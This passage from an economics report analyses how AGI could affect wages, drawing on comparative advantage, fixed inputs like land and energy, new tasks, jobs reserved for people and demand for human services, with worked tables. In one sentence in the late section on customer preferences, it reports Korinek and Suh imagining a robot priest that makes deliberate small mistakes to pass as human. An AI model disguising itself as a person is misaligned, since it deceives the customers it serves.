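Workers whose skills still complement machines may gain, while those whom machines replace exactly see no rise in pay.

### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. He uses comparative advantage, an idea economists developed to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other work to do that task than other producers would.

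Smith supposes that a given amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI produces five times as much as the human doctor, but using it as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the hospital hires the person. The human doctor has a job because there is not enough compute to do everything.

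This explains why people would have work, but it also limits what they could earn. If patients bid up the price of medical care, compute moves into medicine as soon as an hour of AI treatment is worth $2,000. An hour with the human doctor is then worth $400, and the doctor's pay cannot rise above that limit, which is Restrepo's compute-equivalent wage. Smith suggests that people in a very rich society might pay $2,000 for an appointment, but they would not pay a human doctor that much if an equally good AI doctor cost less.

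Suppose machines in the example economy are 100 times as fast as people at half of all tasks and 25 times as fast at the other half. People do some of the second half, where they are less far behind. If σ is 0.5, a machine earns about 44 and a worker 1.78. A worker would also earn 1.78 if machines were as fast as people at the first half and a quarter as fast at the second, because only the machines' relative strengths matter. People therefore gain from comparative advantage, but the gain is modest, and adding more machines does not increase it.

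Some readers of Smith's essay object that compute will become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith replies that people in a richer economy will find more uses for AI, so there will always be valuable uses for compute. The example economy supports this, since a machine's rent stayed at 1 when the number of machines rose tenfold. But a constant rent only keeps wages from falling, and the example assumes that machines compete with people only for work.

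In conference slides, Restrepo explains why people and machines would not simply specialise, using an example in which AI makes bread and people make wine. As compute grows, the economy gets more bread but no more wine, so AI has to make wine as well. Human winemakers keep their jobs but earn only as much as the compute that could replace them. Ricardo's original theory of trade allows this, because a very large country can produce both goods and set their relative price.

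Comparative advantage also assumes that hiring someone costs nothing beyond the wage. In the interview with Patel, Trammell agreed that people might be hard to fit into production designed for machines. A slow or unreliable person could spoil the rest of the work, as one bad task does in Gans and Goldfarb's model. If a worker adds 1 to output but costs 1.2 in supervision and delay, no firm will hire them at any positive wage. Smith has a different practical worry, that a job such as a doctor's could pass from people to AI and back within a decade, by which time the medical schools might have closed.

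### Land, energy and horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that horses needed land in cities and people to look after them, and both had better uses elsewhere. The price of feed was not the problem. AI and people could compete for energy in the same way. If data centres could outbid households for power and land, people could have a comparative advantage in something and still not earn enough to live on.

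When Smith reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed in a new introduction that the argument holds only if something limits AI without limiting people. Compute could be such a limit, since people do not need chips to work. Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. If energy becomes the limit, Smith expects governments to restrict the energy and land data centres can use.

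In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that without such a limit, pay falls in the short run if firms can build AI workers faster than roads, factories and power lines. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, adding AI that perfectly replaces people lowers both wages and the rent on AI. If ordinary capital receives a third of income and stays fixed, a tenfold increase in total human and artificial labour cuts both by 54%.

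Firms can eventually build more roads and power lines, but they cannot make more land. In the example economy, suppose 5% of tasks depend on an input in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and machines can do all the rest. The wage then depends on how easily other inputs can replace the fixed one:

| Machines per worker | Wage, no fixed input | Wage, fixed input, σ = 1 | Wage, fixed input, σ = 0.5 |
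|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.026 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.00035 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.000004 |

When σ is 1, each tenfold increase in machines lowers the wage by only 11%. Productivity growth of just 0.9% a year would keep the wage from falling, even if the number of machines grew 18% a year. When σ is 0.5, the fixed input soon receives nearly all income and the wage falls almost to zero.

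Trammell considers the first of these closer to the economy today, since natural resources receive only a small share of income. But that share could rise once other inputs became abundant. Restrepo expects AGI to help increase the supply of land and energy, for example by mastering fusion. Thompson and colleagues reply that rare earths and physical space could still limit growth.

Barnett accepts that technology could raise wages for many years, but argues that it cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more machines competing for the same land would push pay down. In the past, pay could not stay below what people needed to live on, because workers died and the resulting scarcity of labor raised pay again. With AGI, pay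 could fall to the cost of running a machine, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The argument about physical limits barely supports either number, because those limits could be thousands of years away. A wage collapse within decades would more likely come from shortages of infrastructure, energy or land while technology was still improving. Benzell, by contrast, gives a 71% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

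Comparative advantage does not settle this disagreement. Barnett argues that it is consistent with any wage, however low, and *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point. The answer depends on whether AI runs short of chips before it runs short of a resource people also need, how easily the economy can manage with less of that resource, and whether technology improves faster than machines crowd people out.

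Even if wages collapsed, other income might not. Restrepo shows that wages plus payments for land and other scarce resources would still total more than before AGI, even without any income from compute. In the example with 99 machines per worker and a σ of 0.5, the wage falls to 0.026, but the owners of the fixed input receive 14 per worker. Someone with an average share of the world's land and energy would be much better off, but someone who owned none could not live on their pay. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become far richer as wages collapse because they will have other income, such as from investments. That depends on how many people own such assets, or receive a share of the income from them, by the time their wages fall.

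## New tasks, and work that people want done by people

All the cases so far keep the list of tasks fixed and assume that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work. If either assumption is wrong, demand for human work could persist even if machines can do everything people do today. New tasks might appear that people do better than machines, and customers or governments might insist that people do some of the old ones.

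### What a new task does to pay

When new tasks for people appear, demand for labour rises. This effect, called reinstatement, is the reverse of displacement. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's main historical example, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped cut labour's share of American farm income from 33% to 17% between 1850 and 1870. Meanwhile, factories needed machinists, engineers, managers and clerks, and labour's share of industrial income rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Farming was shrinking relative to industry, so demand for labour in the whole economy rose.

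In one model, each new task replaces an old one. Machines do the oldest tasks, so a new task for people usually replaces one that machines did, which raises labour's share of income.

A firm will give a new task to people only if they do it more cheaply than machines. When the example economy has 99 machines per worker and machines do 95% of tasks, a worker earns 18.5 and a machine rents for 0.68. Workers therefore cost 27 times as much as machines, so a firm will give them the new task only if each can do at least as much of it as 27 machines.

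Suppose new tasks replace 5% of all tasks, all of them previously automated.

| Who does the new tasks | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, as well as they did the old ones | 86 | 18.5 | 22% |
| People, each doing as much as 100 machines | 89 | 24 | 27% |
| People, by law, each doing as much as one machine | 55 | 30 | 55% |

In the second row, firms choose to hire people, and both output and pay rise. In the third, people are no better than machines at the new tasks, so firms would not hire them unless the law required it. The law raises pay by using up a lot of scarce human time, but it cuts output by more than a third.

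Making people faster at their existing tasks can lower the price of their work. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better hammer, which lets carpenters do more carpentry. If other tasks are complements, the price of carpentry falls by more than the quantity rises, and most of the gain goes to everyone else. A new task avoids this by spreading workers over more kinds of work, so they don't flood the market for any one of them.

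### An extra step or a better method

Adding tasks to production can make an economy poorer. Suppose one worker does everything, σ is 0.5 and output is 1. If production needs 10% more tasks, the worker has 9% less time for each, and output falls to 1/1.21, or 0.83. This is why Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed.

Acemoglu and colleagues get a different answer because they assume that a new task reorganises production, so that each old task matters less. In their version of the example, output stays at 1 if the worker is as good at the new tasks as at the old ones, and rises if the worker is better. A firm can refuse a step that makes it less productive, so their version seems to better describe tasks that firms choose to add. Jones and Tonetti's version fits a compulsory form or inspection with no benefit.

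Jones and Tonetti instead treat both new kinds of work and new products as new procedures for old tasks. A wind-turbine technician, for example, does a new job, but generating power is an old task. Inventing a procedure that people use has the same effect as making people more productive at that task.

In principle, a good enough new procedure could return a task from machines to people, but Jones and Tonetti assume that an automated task never goes back. In their simulations, people can therefore keep a task for longer, but their share of tasks can only shrink. If the future produces as much new human work as the past did, those simulations are pessimistic about labour.

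### Measuring new tasks by labour's share

Nobody has a complete list of tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer new ones from industry accounts. For each American industry, they calculate how much labour's share of income should have changed as wages rose relative to the cost of machines, using an elasticity of 0.8. They attribute the rest of the change to displacement if it is negative and to reinstatement if it is positive.

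Suppose labour's share in an industry fell by 5% over five years, when changes in wages and machine costs alone should have raised it by 1%. The unexplained fall of about 6% counts as displacement. The estimates add up these unexplained changes across 43 industries for the earlier period and 61 for the later one.

| Effect on total pay per head of population, per year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
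| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Total growth, including smaller effects | +2.5% | +1.33% |

New tasks almost exactly offset automation in the first period, but offset only half of it in the second. Korinek and colleagues assume that they will also offset half in their modest scenario for 2030, and less than half in the other two. Weaker productivity growth accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.2 percentage point slowdown in pay growth, and the changing balance of tasks for about 0.3.

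If an industry automates some tasks and creates others within the same five years, the method measures only the difference between the two effects, so both are probably larger than the table shows. The method also assumes competitive markets. If firms gained market power after 1987, profits would have grown at labour's expense, and the method would have counted this as automation. The estimates are therefore better evidence that the balance shifted against labour than that a shortage of new tasks caused the shift.

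### Measuring new tasks by job titles

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) look for new work directly, in the Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 job titles. Americans describe their jobs to the Bureau in their own words, and coders match each description to a title in the index. When a description that fits no existing title keeps coming up, the Bureau may add one. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

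Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. They estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held jobs with titles added to the index since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

The 60% is approximate because the Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If 30 of the 100 titles in an occupation are new, the estimate assumes that 30% of its workers do new work. Full records from 1940 show that occupations with more new titles had more people in them, but less than proportionally. Job titles also don't measure how many tasks machines took over in the same years, so demand for labour could have fallen even if a large share of work was new.

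Autor and colleagues therefore also matched the text of American patents since 1920 to occupations. Patents that resemble what an occupation produces, such as a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails, count as augmenting. Patents that resemble what its workers do, such as a 1976 machine for processing mail, count as automating. New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmenting patents, but automating patents did not lead to new titles. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmenting patents and shrank in those exposed to automating patents. To test whether technology was the cause, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern.

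Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since 1980, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid personal and health services. New tasks seem to raise employment as well as pay for the people who get them. Acemoglu and colleagues compared groups of American workers and found that a group that gained 10% more tasks worked 26% more hours per person.

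### When AI can learn the new task too

In the past, machines usually took years or decades to catch up with people at a new task. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, attribute much of the value of new work to new expertise. The Stone Center's summary of the research, *What makes new work different from more work* (2026), reports that people in new work are younger, better educated and better paid, but that the extra pay shrinks as more workers learn the skills. A second paper independently reached the same conclusion with different data, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*.

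An AI system that learned the skills could end the premium much sooner. Training thousands of people as cybersecurity analysts takes years, but once an AI system has learned the work, a company can run as many copies of it as its computers can handle. AI might even do some new jobs from the start if, as Korinek and Suh argue, those jobs only recombine old abilities.

The share of tasks that people do depends on how fast new tasks appear and how long people keep them. Suppose new tasks equal to 1% of all tasks appear each year, and machines do everything else. If people keep each new task for ten years, they always do the latest ten years' worth, which is 10% of all tasks. If they keep it for five years, they do 5%, and if they keep it for one year, they do 1%. With 99 machines per worker, the wage is 30 when people keep tasks for ten years, 18.5 when they keep them for five and 1 when they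 keep them for one.

AI could also make new tasks appear faster. If it doubled the number of new tasks each year and halved the time people kept them, the human share of tasks would not change. Low wages might also encourage inventors to create new tasks, since in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory the relative cost of people and machines affects whether inventors automate existing tasks or create new ones for people. But if machines can do each new task as well as people on the day it appears, people never have it to themselves, and the number of new tasks makes no difference to wages.

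The historical record is therefore weak evidence about AI that learns quickly. It shows that economies can create a great deal of new work over decades, but the machines of the time could not learn most of that work.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy with two groups of workers, routine workers who compete with robots and cognitive workers who compete with AI. Robots eventually do about 95% of routine tasks and AI about 99% of cognitive ones. Tasks within each group are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. The labour share settles at about 40% without new tasks, but recovers to about 60% if new tasks balance automation.

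Unemployment approaches half of the workforce if no new tasks appear and most displaced workers lose their jobs instead of taking lower pay. It settles between 10% and 20% if new tasks balance automation and fewer displaced workers become unemployed.

Wossnig bases the middle value for reinstatement on Acemoglu and Restrepo's measurement for the years after 1987. But the model assumes that new tasks go to people and are as productive as the tasks machines took over. The 20-point difference in the labour share therefore measures how much reinstatement would matter, not how likely it is.

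### Jobs reserved for people

Korinek and Suh consider jobs that society keeps for people even though machines could do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They call these "nostalgic jobs", a term from earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs. If there are enough of these jobs, human work stays scarce and wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything.

The share of tasks that must be reserved for people depends on the number of machines. With 99 machines per worker, people are 1% of all workers and machines, so reserving only 1% of tasks for them leaves the wage at 1, as it was when machines did 99% of tasks. Reserving more tasks raises the wage, up to the peak for that number of machines.

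| Machines per worker | Reserved share must exceed | Share that gives the highest wage | Highest wage | Output (with nothing reserved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 10% | 30 | 55 (100) |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 266 | 516 (1,000) |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1% | 2,550 | 5,050 (10,000) |

Priests, judges and lawmakers hold well under 1% of American jobs. If their share of tasks is similar, reserving only their work for people would not raise the general wage in an economy with 99 machines per worker. With thousands of machines per worker, it could raise wages a great deal if other people could enter those jobs. But a court system does not need millions of judges, so most workers probably could not enter them.

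Reserving a constant share of tasks for people also cannot raise wages forever. If 10% of tasks always need people, the wage cannot rise above 100. For wages to grow as fast as possible in Korinek and Suh's model, the reserved share would have to shrink by 9% a year, halving about every eight years.

In the table, which holds the number of machines fixed, the reserve that is best for wages reduces output by about half. The loss would be larger in practice, because a reserve lowers the rent on machines and gives investors less reason to build them. This helps explain why Korinek and Suh find that holding back automation eventually sacrifices almost all potential output.

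Governments might also abandon such rules. Korinek and Suh suggest that if AI judges became much fairer and more consistent than human ones, people might no longer accept verdicts from error-prone humans. These rules are most likely to last where people value human judgement for its own sake, for example because they want to be able to vote lawmakers out.

### Work that customers want from a person

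A customer who prefers a human carer values the person's presence, so paying for it doesn't waste output the way an unwanted rule requiring human workers would. But we can learn little from today's prices about how strong that preference is, because most patients who pay for a nurse have no equally good machine available.

Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, but people still pay to watch human tournaments. A tournament supports only a few professionals, though, since millions can watch the same game. Spending on performers could therefore grow a lot without creating many jobs. Spending on care is more likely to create jobs, because each carer can look after only a few people at once.

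New job titles in the census are indirect evidence that richer societies buy more personal services. Some, such as tattooer, conference planner and drama therapist, seem to reflect changing tastes and incomes more than new technology. But much of the new service work for people without degrees has been poorly paid. Anyone can offer a human presence, so customers' preference for it raises pay only if total demand is large compared with the number of people looking for work.

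Customers also have to know that they are dealing with a person. Korinek and Suh imagine a robot priest with more emotional intelligence than a human one, which might make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. If customers cannot tell the difference, robots can replace human workers even where customers would pay extra for a person. Someone would have to certify that workers were human, at least for services delivered through a screen.

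### How much spending it would take

Suppose machines can do everything, and the only work that pays well is service that customers want from a person, such as care, teaching or live performance. Suppose also that 80 cents of every dollar spent on these services goes to workers, and the rest pays for buildings, equipment and profit. For workers to receive 20% of national income, people would have to spend 25% of national income on these services.

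Some income goes into building new machines, and buyers are unlikely to care whether people or robots build a data centre. Spending on human service has to come out of the rest. Jones and Tonetti put American investment at 20% of output, while households in Korinek and Suh's fast-growing economy invest 56%.

| Labour share to support | Human services, share of all income | Share of spending left after investing 20% | Share of spending left after investing 56% |
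|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 16% | 28% |
| 20% | 25% | 31% | 57% |
| 30% | 37.5% | 47% | 85% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 78% | impossible |

Americans now spend about 18% of GDP on health care, including drugs and equipment. Keeping the labour share at 50%, slightly below its present level in American business, would require spending three and a half times that share of GDP on services where customers insist on a human worker. If the economy invested 56% of its output, the labour share could not exceed 35% even if people bought only those services.

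Wages can be high even when labour's share of income is small. In the example economy with 99 machines per worker, suppose people spend 12.5% of their income on human services and all workers provide them. Total income per worker is 110, of which workers receive 10%, so the wage is 11. Without demand for these services, the wage would be 1. With ten times as many machines, it would be 110, as long as people still spent 12.5% of their income on human services.

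That condition becomes harder to meet as the economy grows. Customers first have to pay a person 11 for work that a machine would do for 1, and later they have to pay 110. Restrepo expects a limit on what people will pay for work such as hospitality and literature. If there is one, the share of spending that goes to this work would eventually shrink. If people value human company enough that their spending on such work keeps up with their income, wages can grow as fast as the economy.

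Workers would be able to buy many more machine-made goods, but not more of each other's time. When 80 cents of every dollar spent on a service goes to the person who provides it, an hour's pay buys 48 minutes of somebody else's work, however high wages rise.
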